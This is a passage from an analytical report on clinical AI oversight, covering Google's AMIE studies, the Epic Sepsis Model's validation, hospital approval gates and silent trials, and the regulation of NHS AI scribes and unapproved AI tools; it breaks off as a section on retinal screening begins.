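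The argument is weaker against people who consult ChatGPT about themselves. Since November 2026, OpenAI's advice rule has covered only tools that advise others, so the company would struggle to claim that a patient broke the rule by asking about their own symptoms. OpenAI can still point to its general warnings that ChatGPT does not replace a doctor.

It is reasonable for the companies to make hospitals responsible for arranging the review, because a provider usually cannot see how a hospital uses an answer. A request for a dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, may look the same whether a doctor will read the reply, a student will use it for revision or a program will forward it to the pharmacy. Only the hospital knows how the reply will be used and can give its doctors enough time to check it.

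That defence does not work for the companies' own consumer products, where they control the whole service. It is also less convincing for agents, because a model's command to submit an order passes through the provider's servers. The provider may still not know whether the hospital's software holds the order for a signature, but it could require medical customers to register, describe the step at which a clinician approves each order, and report how often clinicians change the model's proposals. This would cost money and delay some useful tools, and a dishonest customer could lie, but OpenAI ran a registration scheme when its business was much smaller.

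## AMIE: a research system's path from simulated to real patients

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. Google controls it much more tightly than it controls MedGemma. Google has not released AMIE as a product, and patients have used it only in studies. In August 2026, Google wrote that AMIE "remains a research system" and needs more research before clinics can responsibly deploy it.

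This restriction does not cover the technology behind AMIE. The version that patients used in 2025 ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, with no extra medical training. Google's researchers added instructions and software to guide the model through the stages of a consultation, and have published much of the design. A start-up could build something similar, subject to device law and its model provider's terms. In the United States, a chatbot that gave diagnoses to patients would not qualify for the decision support exemption.

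### Tests with patient actors

Google first tested AMIE on actors, in a format that medical schools use to examine students. An actor plays a patient from a written scenario, and examiners score the consultation. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* describes the main experiment, which used 159 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. Actors consulted either AMIE or a primary care doctor. AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the doctors did, and did better on 30 of the 32 measures that specialist doctors scored and 25 of the 26 that the actors scored.

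Google has since extended these tests. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compared AMIE with 21 doctors on 100 multi-visit scenarios, and specialists judged its treatment plans no worse than the doctors'. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* reports that a video version performed at expert level in 300 consultations with actors. AMIE has done less well in some specialist work. *Advancing AMIE towards specialist care and real-world validation* (Karthikesalingam and Natarajan, 2024) reports that it beat trainees but not experienced oncologists on 50 invented breast cancer cases.

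Testing with actors puts no patients at risk, and the researchers know the right answer. But the doctors in the main experiment had to work by text chat, which few of them normally do, and the actors had the relevant facts in front of them, whereas real users may leave some out. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes an experiment in which a language model diagnosed written cases accurately by itself but did far worse when members of the public described the same cases to it. Some participants gave incomplete information or misread the model's answers. AMIE may suffer less from this because it asks follow-up questions, but a test with actors cannot show whether it does.

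### Withholding advice until a doctor approves it

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests a version called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, which interviews patients but leaves all individual medical advice to a doctor. The paper defines such advice as a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, or a tailored recommendation of treatment, tests, referrals or lifestyle changes.

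One AI agent interviews the patient. It takes a history, asks questions that help distinguish between the likely diagnoses, and gives the patient a summary to correct. A second agent checks every reply for individual advice before the patient sees it and rewrites the reply if necessary. It makes at most three attempts, to limit the patient's wait. The researchers added this check because worried patients press for an answer, and a model trained to be helpful may give one. When an actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE declined to discuss specific possibilities.

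A third agent then writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. This is prior review, but the doctor can do it when convenient instead of sitting through the interview.

Actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career doctors, and once with one of a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, these clinicians had to withhold advice. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and 19 other doctors judged the results.

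| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (scored by an AI model) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall result rated poor or worse | 20% | 25% | 35% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans, who had no training in this unusual way of working. Doctors in particular are used to telling patients what they think. The first row also depends on what counts as advice, which is not clearly defined. In one borderline case, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. The raters judged none of g-AMIE's lapses to be definite advice, but only one person rated each consultation. When three people had labelled earlier AMIE conversations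 for advice, they agreed only 80% of the time.

The doctors' edits did not reliably improve g-AMIE's work. They improved its diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. When doctors edited the early-career doctors' notes, they improved the diagnosis in about 12. Some of this difference is expected, because edits to a good draft are less likely to improve it and more likely to make it worse. Vedadi and colleagues also point out that the reviewers had no training in the task, could not question the patient, and may have disagreed with the raters about what a good note looks like. The reviewers did consistently correct facts that g-AMIE had made up. Still, the result counts against assuming that a doctor's approval always adds safety, and it shows that the worry about doctors changing good doses into bad ones is not just theoretical.

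Review also took doctors about 60% of the time that a complete text consultation had taken in an earlier study. One reason was that g-AMIE wrote much longer notes than the humans did.

### The clinic study in Boston

Google employees and hospital doctors together ran AMIE's first test on real patients from April to November 2025 at a large primary care practice belonging to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) report the results in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. Schaekermann (2026) announced the peer-reviewed version in October 2026 in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

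The hospital's ethics board approved the protocol, the patients gave written consent, and the team registered the study in advance. The registration is only a limited check, because its summary doesn't match what Brodeur and colleagues report. In the summary, as copied in MedPath's *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting* while the study was still enrolling, the primary endpoint is recruitment and the check of patients' charts is planned for after four weeks. Brodeur and colleagues list safety, conversation quality and user experience as the pre-registered primary outcomes, and they checked charts after eight weeks. The team may have amended the registration, or the registration's formal list of outcomes may differ from the summary.

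The study accepted adults who already belonged to the practice, had booked an urgent appointment for a single complaint, and could use a laptop or desktop computer in English. The team excluded anyone the clinic's triage staff judged to need emergency care. It also excluded patients known to be pregnant, because of the ethics board's constraints, and patients with mental health complaints, because nobody had tested AMIE on such complaints even in simulation.

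Up to five days before the appointment, each patient chatted with AMIE from home. A doctor, one of seven who took turns as supervisor, watched the whole chat through a video call with screen sharing. The patient knew about the supervisor but could not see them. The supervisor had to interrupt if any of four things happened:

1. There was an immediate concern that the patient would harm themselves or someone else.
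2. The patient became significantly distressed because of the AI.
3. The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
4. The patient asked to stop.

After the chat, the supervisor talked to the patient on the same call, addressed concerns, and corrected any errors or made-up statements. The patient's own doctor then received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. The team tried this procedure on ten patients first, paused to review all the data, and continued without changes.

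Unlike g-AMIE, the clinic version told patients at the end of the chat which diagnoses were possible, as topics to discuss with their doctor, without anyone approving the list first. The team was stricter about treatment. AMIE wrote a management plan for each patient, covering tests, treatment and follow-up, but the researchers hid the plans from both patients and doctors and used them only for evaluation. This came close to a silent trial, though a fully silent one is impossible for a chatbot because patients must see its questions. However, patients who asked could still get suggestions of next steps to raise with their doctor.

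Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished the chat and 98 of those attended their appointment. Technical problems and departures from the protocol accounted for most of the others. Two patients had to leave because they turned out to have a pregnancy-related or mental health concern, although the clinic had booked them for something else. An unsupervised service with the same exclusions would need a way to identify such patients.

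### Results of the clinic study

The supervisors did not stop any chat. Brodeur and colleagues report that supervisors made remarks to patients on three occasions. One supervisor asked about symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's description of a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the version in The Lancet, reports that supervisors corrected or added to "as many as six" chats.

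Three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's chart eight weeks after the appointment and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of 98 cases (90%). The match was among AMIE's first three suggestions in 73 cases (75%) and was its top suggestion in 55 (56%). The 90% figure is generous because the list could contain up to seven diagnoses.

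The final diagnosis was also a less firm standard in 52 of the 98 cases, where no test had confirmed it. In those cases it was largely the opinion of the clinic doctor, who had usually been sent AMIE's list. If the list influenced the diagnosis, it would have inflated AMIE's measured accuracy. Accuracy was somewhat higher in these cases than in the 46 confirmed by a test, which fits this explanation, but the unconfirmed cases may also have been simpler and needed fewer tests. The researchers describe accuracy in the confirmed cases as high too, so this problem is unlikely to account for most of the result.

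Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and hidden plans with those of the clinic doctors, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, though with only 98 patients, this does not prove that the two were equal. The clinic doctors' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. These doctors had examined the patient, read the medical record and, in many cases, read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. A system that cannot examine patients has good reason to suggest more tests, but those tests would still add to a clinic's costs.

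The chats probably affected care. Clinic doctors returned 60 surveys, and in 16 they said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. In the other 44, they found the material helpful in 33 and somewhat harmful in one, and in 25 they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The study does not show whether those changes were for the better.

Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat, but fewer than half found AMIE honest and trustworthy or trusted it to keep their information confidential. Patients consistently rated AMIE lower on trust than actors had in the simulations.

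### What no stops in 100 chats can show

Brodeur and colleagues conclude that using AMIE before urgent appointments "is safe and feasible" in a practice like this one. The feasibility claim is fair, but the safety claim goes too far, as simple arithmetic shows.

Let p be the chance that a supervisor has to stop a chat, and assume that p is the same for every chat and that the chats are independent. The chance that one chat passes without a stop is 1 − p, so the chance that n chats all pass is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run without any stops is very unlikely. Statisticians commonly look for the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time, and treat higher values as implausible:

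(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The equation becomes −np ≈ −3, and therefore:

p ≈ 3/n

For 100 chats, this 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/100, or 3%, and the exact value is 2.95%. The study is therefore compatible with supervisors having to stop anywhere from none to almost 3 of every 100 chats. The practice had 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and 3% of those would be more than 40. If the true rate were 1%, the team would still have had a 37% chance of seeing no stops.

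The team would have needed about 3,000 chats without a stop to bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000. Many of the harms that matter most in primary care, such as sending home a patient who is having a heart attack, might well be rarer than that.

The upper bound for any one version of AMIE is looser, at about 6%, because each model had only about 50 chats. After the first 50, the system had become slow, so the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model. The researchers expected the change to reduce performance only slightly, which is plausible, but this was an expectation rather than a measured result.

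Stops are also a narrow measure. If the three times a supervisor made a remark count as events, the upper bound is about 7.6%, the rate at which three or fewer events in 100 chats would happen 5% of the time. With six events, the bound is about 11.5%. Most of these remarks may have made no difference to the patient's health, but nobody would have made them in an unsupervised chat.

### Why the study cannot show safety without a supervisor

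The supervisors' presence arguably matters little. They stayed silent in nearly all of the chats, so AMIE would probably have said much the same in those with nobody watching. They also stopped none, which counts in favour of less supervision, since 20 stopped chats would have clearly shown that AMIE needed supervisors.

This argument holds only if the supervisors noticed every dangerous chat, which the study did not test. A supervisor who missed a warning sign would have recorded no stop, as if the chat had been safe. If supervisors noticed only half of the dangerous chats, a danger rate of p would produce stops at a rate of p/2, and the upper bound on p would double from 3% to 6%. Panels of three doctors later read the transcripts and rated AMIE's questioning favourably in nearly every case, which is some reassurance. But they scored the quality of the conversation and were not asked to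 count dangers that the supervisor had missed.

Patients may also behave differently when a doctor is watching. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that patients were probably less inclined to test the system's limits, for example by using something they had read online to argue with it. An unwatched patient might give up halfway or ask for a prescription. The supervisors also helped some patients get started, and older patients often needed longer.

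If AMIE had made a serious mistake, the supervisor could have corrected it in the talk after the chat, or the doctor who saw the patient within five days could have caught it. Good outcomes for these patients are therefore evidence about AMIE together with two doctors. The study does not show how the same patients would have fared if AMIE's answer had been final.

The study also included no emergencies. The clinic had screened them out, and no participant had to be sent to emergency care, so AMIE never had to recognise a real one. Recognising emergencies may be the most important ability for a system that patients use before they have spoken to anyone.

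A further limitation is that the study had no comparison group. Doctors also miss emergencies and order unnecessary tests, so researchers would need a similar group of patients who received ordinary care to find out whether AMIE makes these errors more or less common. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) accept that, without such a group, the study cannot support numerical claims about AMIE's benefit.

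Giving an experimental chatbot to patients without supervisors would have been reckless. But a first study with supervisors cannot provide the evidence for removing them. That evidence has to come from later studies that relax supervision gradually, as Utah is trying to do with prescriptions in a live service. Google has not published the error rate or the number of patients that would justify relaxing supervision of AMIE.

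### The randomised study with Included Health

Google's next step is a randomised trial with Included Health, an American company that provides care by phone and video. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced it on 3 February 2026 in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. If an ethics board approves it, the trial would recruit consenting patients across the United States and compare care involving the AI with standard practice. Random assignment would supply the comparison group that the Boston study lacked.

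An ethics board has since approved the trial, according to Google Research. In July 2026, the American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026) still described the trial as it was announced in February. Neither company appears to have published results by early December 2026, and it is unclear how many patients, if any, have enrolled. A public registration for the trial is hard to find.

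The announcement does not give a target number of patients, which will affect whether the trial can detect an increase in serious errors. Suppose that 1% of patients in ordinary care suffer a serious error and that the AI doubles this to 2%. The trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A trial of a few hundred could show that patients like the service or that it saves doctors' time, but it would probably miss a doubling of serious errors.

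Schaekermann and Chen also do not explain how closely doctors will supervise AMIE. If a doctor reviews every case before the patient gets any advice, the trial can show whether care with AMIE and a doctor is better than care with a doctor alone. It could show whether the doctor's review is still necessary only if some patients received AMIE's advice without that review.

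## Hospitals: testing and approval before a tool goes live

Google has kept AMIE inside studies while it gathers evidence. Hospitals, by contrast, have often used purchased software on ordinary patients before learning how accurate it is. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, an American tool that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail.

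### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, released the model in 2018. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the record system alerts staff when a score passes a threshold. Earlier warning could save lives, since each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before independent researchers published results.

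In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published the most influential test, *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients*. They checked the model's scores for 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis would have a higher score than one without it 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83.

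At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases (67%). It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and about seven in eight of those were false alarms. An alert could most help patients whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, but the model flagged only 183 of them.

Epic objected that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and ignored the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. But if the model needs tuning at each site, a hospital could not learn from Epic's own accuracy figures how well its copy worked, and had to measure that for itself. Later tests elsewhere support this. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside validations, so the model did as well as Epic had reported in some places and slightly worse than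 guessing in others.

One likely reason for the poor results is that the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the doctor learns little from a score that rises afterwards. In November 2022, Epic released a second version that addressed this problem and was trained using a clinical definition of sepsis. It also allowed each hospital to retrain the model on data from its own past patients.

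Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four American health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, about twice the share for the old version. Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours, unless the hospital silenced repeats. The study was not designed to show whether the alerts reduce deaths.

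The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's setting, and could have learned this only by testing the model on its own patients. In the first hour of a visit, the model also gives no reliable score until a blood count is back. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the definition of sepsis in that window, so a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would have caught about 42% of all cases. An alert would have had little time to help those early patients.

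Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version as of August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, nearly three years after the second came out, although the second did better at all four systems at every threshold.

### How a tool moves through a hospital's release gates

A release gate is a point at which a tool needs stated evidence and a named approver before it moves to wider or less supervised use. Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, has one of the better-documented sets of gates, called ABCDS Oversight (Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support). *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes its four phases: model development, silent evaluation, measurement of effectiveness in limited use, and general deployment. A committee reviews the evidence at checkpoints,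 which act as stop points according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*. Duke had 52 models in the programme when it published the framework.

The dosing tool from the first section is the example here, with invented pass marks. Its developers first register it, stating what it is for, which patients it covers, what data it reads and who is responsible for it. Michael Pencina of Duke, in a talk summarised in *Key takeaways from Stanford’s symposium on AI for Data Science*, placed registration directly after identifying a use for the tool. The committee does not need proof of accuracy yet, but it should refuse a tool that lacks a clear purpose or an owner.

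A hospital must also decide which software to register. The committee at UW Health in Wisconsin oversees tools that affect clinical care, including forecasts of how long patients will stay, but not a model that predicts whether someone will pay a bill. According to *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, the committee may also leave out FDA-approved devices that the hospital cannot modify and whose performance is well known, such as software that reads retinal photographs.

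For local validation, the developers run the dosing tool on the hospital's own past records. UW Health requires this test for vendors' products as well as its own. Its committee considers the share of cases a tool catches, the share of its alarms that are right, the number of alarms, fairness and cost. Duke's committee might allow the dosing tool at most 25 harmful proposals per 1,000 overall, and at most 40 per 1,000 in any large group of patients. If the tool made 20 per 1,000 overall but 60 per 1,000 among patients with kidney disease, it would not pass local validation until the developers fixed the problem or excluded those patients.

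### What a silent trial adds

A silent trial tests the dosing tool on live records, which contain gaps and typing errors. In older records, staff have already fixed some of these problems. The hospital can also check whether the tool answers quickly enough and how often it fails to answer.

The number of orders matters. If the tool's true rate of harmful proposals is p and the trial covers n orders, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

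1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If p is 2%, the hospital needs about 3,000 orders to measure it to within half a percentage point. If 5% of those orders are for patients with severe kidney disease, the trial includes only 150 orders for them, which at that rate would produce about three harmful proposals. Three is too few to tell whether the tool is more dangerous for these patients, who are among those most at risk from a wrong dose. The hospital could run the trial longer or keep these patients out of the next phase.

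Somebody also has to judge the disagreements, because when the tool's hidden dose differs from the doctor's, the doctor may be wrong. The hospital could ask pharmacists to judge both doses without telling them which is which, but this takes a lot of skilled staff time.

A silent trial also prevents a predictive model's alerts from influencing the outcomes used to judge it. In the 2026 study of the sepsis model, a patient counted as having a suspected infection if doctors ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave antibiotics. A live alert may lead a doctor to do both, and the patient may then count as a sepsis case that the model predicted. The model would then look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, although sepsis rates at the four systems did not change noticeably when the new version went live. They would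 have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care and could not turn them off.

A hospital in this position can still run a new version silently while the old one keeps sending alerts. The comparison is less clean because the old alerts affect what doctors order, but it is much better than switching versions with no local data.

### Limited use, monitoring and withdrawal

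During limited use, the committee lets doctors on a few wards see the dosing tool's drafts. The hospital can then measure how well the doctors review the drafts and how much extra work the reviews take. If the doctors catch far fewer harmful doses than the committee expected, the tool should not move to wider use, even if its software performs as it did in the silent trial.

Approval for general use should not be permanent either. A laboratory may change its units, a new guideline may lower the recommended dose, or the vendor may update the model. *AEGIS* reports that Duke monitors its tools through periodic human review, and proposes a more automatic system. The system uses a statistical test to detect changes in the data and sorts each version of a model into one of four categories: approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection. It would probably detect a sudden change sooner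 than a committee that meets every few months. But people still have to choose its thresholds, and a bad choice could leave a harmful tool running for just as long.

A hospital can withdraw the dosing tool by removing its access and having doctors prescribe as they did before, but this may be hard if staff have come to rely on it, as the four health systems relied on sepsis alerts. It therefore makes sense to decide before launch what would cause a withdrawal, who can order one at night, and how the ward will work without the tool. Duke University (2026) recommends that health systems define who owns the risks of each tool across its whole life. Without an owner, a tool can keep running because nobody is responsible for turning it off.

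### The Clinical Harness proposal

In *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue that success in silent deployment does not by itself justify activating a tool. They also write that "Registration does not authorize live use." Their four phases are validation of each component, silent deployment, evaluation with clinicians in charge, and monitored use. Moving a tool from one phase to the next requires acceptance criteria set in advance, named clinical and technical owners, a way to reverse the change, and a record of unresolved risks.

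The Clinical Harness is a proposal, and Xu and colleagues have not written software for it or tested it on patients. In their worked example, osteoporosis care, they specify nine AI "skills" that range from patient education to planning spinal surgery.

The proposal's most useful idea is to enforce the gates in software. Each skill would have a card listing its intended patients, inputs, supporting evidence and required review. The harness would check the card whenever a program called the skill. It could block a bone-density tool from reading a CT scan made with settings outside the range its developers had tested. The treatment skill could recommend a type of medicine but could not prescribe or adjust a dose, and a clinician would have to confirm the plan. In effect, the permissions that already stop a read-only program from writing orders would also depend on the evidence for each use.

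Xu and colleagues also note that two tools can each pass their tests and still be unsafe together. One may define a fracture differently from the other, or give its result in different units. They therefore want separate evidence for the combination. This seems right, but it could be very expensive, because nine tools can form 36 pairs, even without counting longer chains. A hospital would have to limit itself to the few combinations it needs.

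The harness would not remove the need for judgement. Xu and colleagues accept that it cannot make an unvalidated model safe, and that a technically correct block can still fail if it adds to an already excessive number of alerts. Waiting at each gate can also harm patients. If a tool does prevent harmful doses, patients on wards without it keep receiving them while the committee collects data. This is a good reason to keep low-risk trials short, but it assumes that the tool works, which the trials are meant to establish.

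### American guidance for hospitals

On 17 September 2025, the Joint Commission, a non-profit organisation that accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies and others, issued joint guidance (Katten, *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*). According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), an article in the medical journal JAMA, hospitals should ask vendors for model cards and data on bias, test tools on local data, audit them regularly for bias, and train staff for their particular roles. They should also report safety events involving AI to independent bodies, confidentially and with patients' identities removed. Shared reports could have helped with the sepsis model by giving a hospital with a poor result a way to warn the others.

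CHAI followed with detailed playbooks on 27 May 2026, according to its *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026). A week later, the Joint Commission launched a certification in the responsible use of AI. The certification covers five areas, including governance, data management, and monitoring of safety and performance, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. It is voluntary, and the Joint Commission does not certify individual tools.

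A certified hospital could therefore still run a poor sepsis model, but certification is evidence that it has a process for detecting one. Certifying the process is reasonable given how much the same model's results varied between hospitals, and national approval of the software would not have established which threshold Michigan should use. However, a voluntary scheme will probably appeal most to hospitals that already have a committee and a data team.

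Small hospitals have few cases to test a model on, as well as few staff to do the testing. To measure the share of sepsis cases that a model catches to within 10 percentage points, a hospital needs about 90 cases. A hospital with 50 a year would need almost two years to collect that many, whereas Michigan recorded 1,345 in four months. Small hospitals could pool their results or use those of a larger hospital with similar patients. Either would be better than relying on the vendor's figures alone. CHAI quotes a representative of community health centres who praised the playbooks for taking limited capacity and shared services into account.

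### NHS England's warning about note-taking software

In England, the NHS tried to stop the use of AI scribes that had already spread. These tools, which the NHS calls ambient voice technology, record a consultation and turn it into notes or letters. An error can be serious because the next doctor may prescribe based on the note.

NHS England, which leads England's health service, published *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025) on 27 April. The guidance promoted the tools to doctors and set minimum standards for the products. On 9 June, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer followed up with a letter saying that non-compliant products were "still being widely used in clinical practice" and that many vendors had not met basic standards. Sky News (2025) obtained the letter and reported that NHS England had demanded an end to the use of non-compliant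 software.

SSLMCs, a group of local committees that represent GPs, summarised the requirements. Any product that summarised consultations needed at least Class 1 medical device status from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator. The hospital or practice had to complete clinical safety and data protection assessments before deployment. SSLMCs added that a trained clinical safety officer must oversee each deployment and that a clinician must check every output before it enters the record.

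Class 1 is the lowest-risk class, and makers need certification from an outside body only from Class IIa upwards, so the requirement did much less to establish a scribe's accuracy than the term "medical device" might suggest. Most of the work of establishing accuracy fell to hospitals and practices, as did the legal risk. NHS England warned that the local trust, practice or individual clinician would be liable for using a non-compliant product, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025).

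Liability gives doctors a reason to care about software safety, but it does not help them check the software. David Wrigley of the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, told Sky News that GPs lacked the technical knowledge to check the products and that NHS England should do it. SSLMCs considered it unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own safety officer. Regional bodies were supposed to help, but often could not yet do so consistently. A small practice could comply with the letter by not using a scribe, but it would have struggled to approve one properly.

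NHS England responded with a national registry of suppliers in January 2026. *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* puts the number of suppliers at 19. These suppliers certify themselves. According to NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, it makes only "preliminary completion checks" and endorses none of them, and NHS organisations have instructions to deploy the technology "at pace". The registry saves each practice from collecting the same documents, but nobody at national level tests whether the scribes get drug names right.

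The MHRA then removed the device requirement for many AI scribes. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, a scribe that only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review is not a medical device. A scribe that suggests diagnoses is a device, even if its maker adds a disclaimer. A program that saves its own notes and orders tests without a clinician's review is also a device. A plain summariser becomes one if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis", even though the software is the same.

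The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that summarising involves judgement about what matters, and that a missing detail can change a diagnosis. The college also expects clinicians and hospitals to bear more of the responsibility for errors. The MHRA has a fair point that a written record is not a diagnosis, and doctors have always relied on imperfect notes. But its position depends on clinicians reading the drafts carefully, and a doctor who uses a scribe to save time has an obvious reason to skim. A month later, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported that Healthwatch England, the patients' watchdog, had found such errors. An error count would show whether scribes make records worse overall only if it came with the number of consultations and the error rate in notes that doctors type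 themselves.

With less device regulation, a hospital's own checks matter more. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the MHRA, says hospital boards should secure contractual rights to audit suppliers and manage changes, including updates to the AI model. They should also review any new function that could alter a product's legal status. This is sensible because NHS England expects AI scribes to start ordering medicines and tests, and a vendor could add that function in an update to software that a hospital had approved for taking notes.

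### How widely staff use unapproved tools

Approval committees can act only on software they know about. In a 2025 survey of 2,108 GPs, reported in Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, 28% used AI tools in their clinical work. Of all the GPs surveyed, 11% used only tools they had obtained themselves, and another 4% used both their own tools and ones from their practice. So more than half of the GPs who used AI had obtained at least some of their tools themselves.

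Hospital doctors seem to do this too. The Royal College of Physicians' *Snapshot of UK physicians*, a survey from June 2025, found that 69% of 305 respondents used personal access to ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot for clinical questions, and 21% used a personal note-taking tool. The figure for all physicians is probably lower, because 30% of the 571 who answered a related question about how often they used AI said they never did. Even if nobody outside the 305 used chatbots this way, about 210 of the 571, or 37%, would still have done so. The college had emailed more than 18,000 members, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

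These doctors were not necessarily breaking a rule. In *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, a January 2025 survey of 1,005 British GPs, only 3% said their employer had prohibited generative AI, while 85% said their employer had not encouraged it. Many employers had apparently not decided either way. The law may still restrict a tool where the hospital has no rule. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) notes that tools used for clinical purposes in the European Union must first pass a conformity assessment, which ChatGPT has not done.

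An American survey covered unauthorised tools more directly. Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* (2026) reports that 17% of 518 health workers and administrators admitted in December 2025 to having used one. EMARKETER's *Unapproved AI use in hospitals grows as doctors seek faster workflows* reports that about one in ten had used one for direct patient care. Wolters Kluwer sells AI products to hospitals and benefits from concern about the alternatives. But people tend to under-report breaking their employer's rules, so the true figure could well be higher.

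Among those who had used unauthorised tools, 45% mainly wanted to work faster, and 24% preferred the tools' functions to those of the approved ones. A hospital that takes two years to approve a scribe should therefore expect some of its doctors to use unapproved ones on their phones in the meantime. Supplying registered scribes quickly may reduce unapproved use in England more than the June 2025 letter did, although none of these surveys asked the same question before and after the letter. But as long as suppliers certify themselves, doctors who switch to a registered scribe still depend on their hospital or practice to test it.

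## Retinal screening and skin cancer triage: diagnosis without a doctor's review

A few products have regulatory authorisation to give patients a result that no doctor has reviewed, whereas sepsis alerts and AI scribes leave the decision to a doctor, at least in principle. Two are IDx-DR, an American system that checks the eyes of people with diabetes, and DERM, a British system that separates harmless skin lesions from possible cancers. Both analyse images, so neither could qualify for the American exemption for decision support software.

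### IDx-DR's trial in primary care

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR moves the examination to the clinic where patients already go for their diabetes. A staff member photographs both retinas and uploads the pictures, and the result arrives within minutes. According to Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018), a patient with more than mild retinopathy should see an eye specialist, and a patient with a negative result should be retested in a year.

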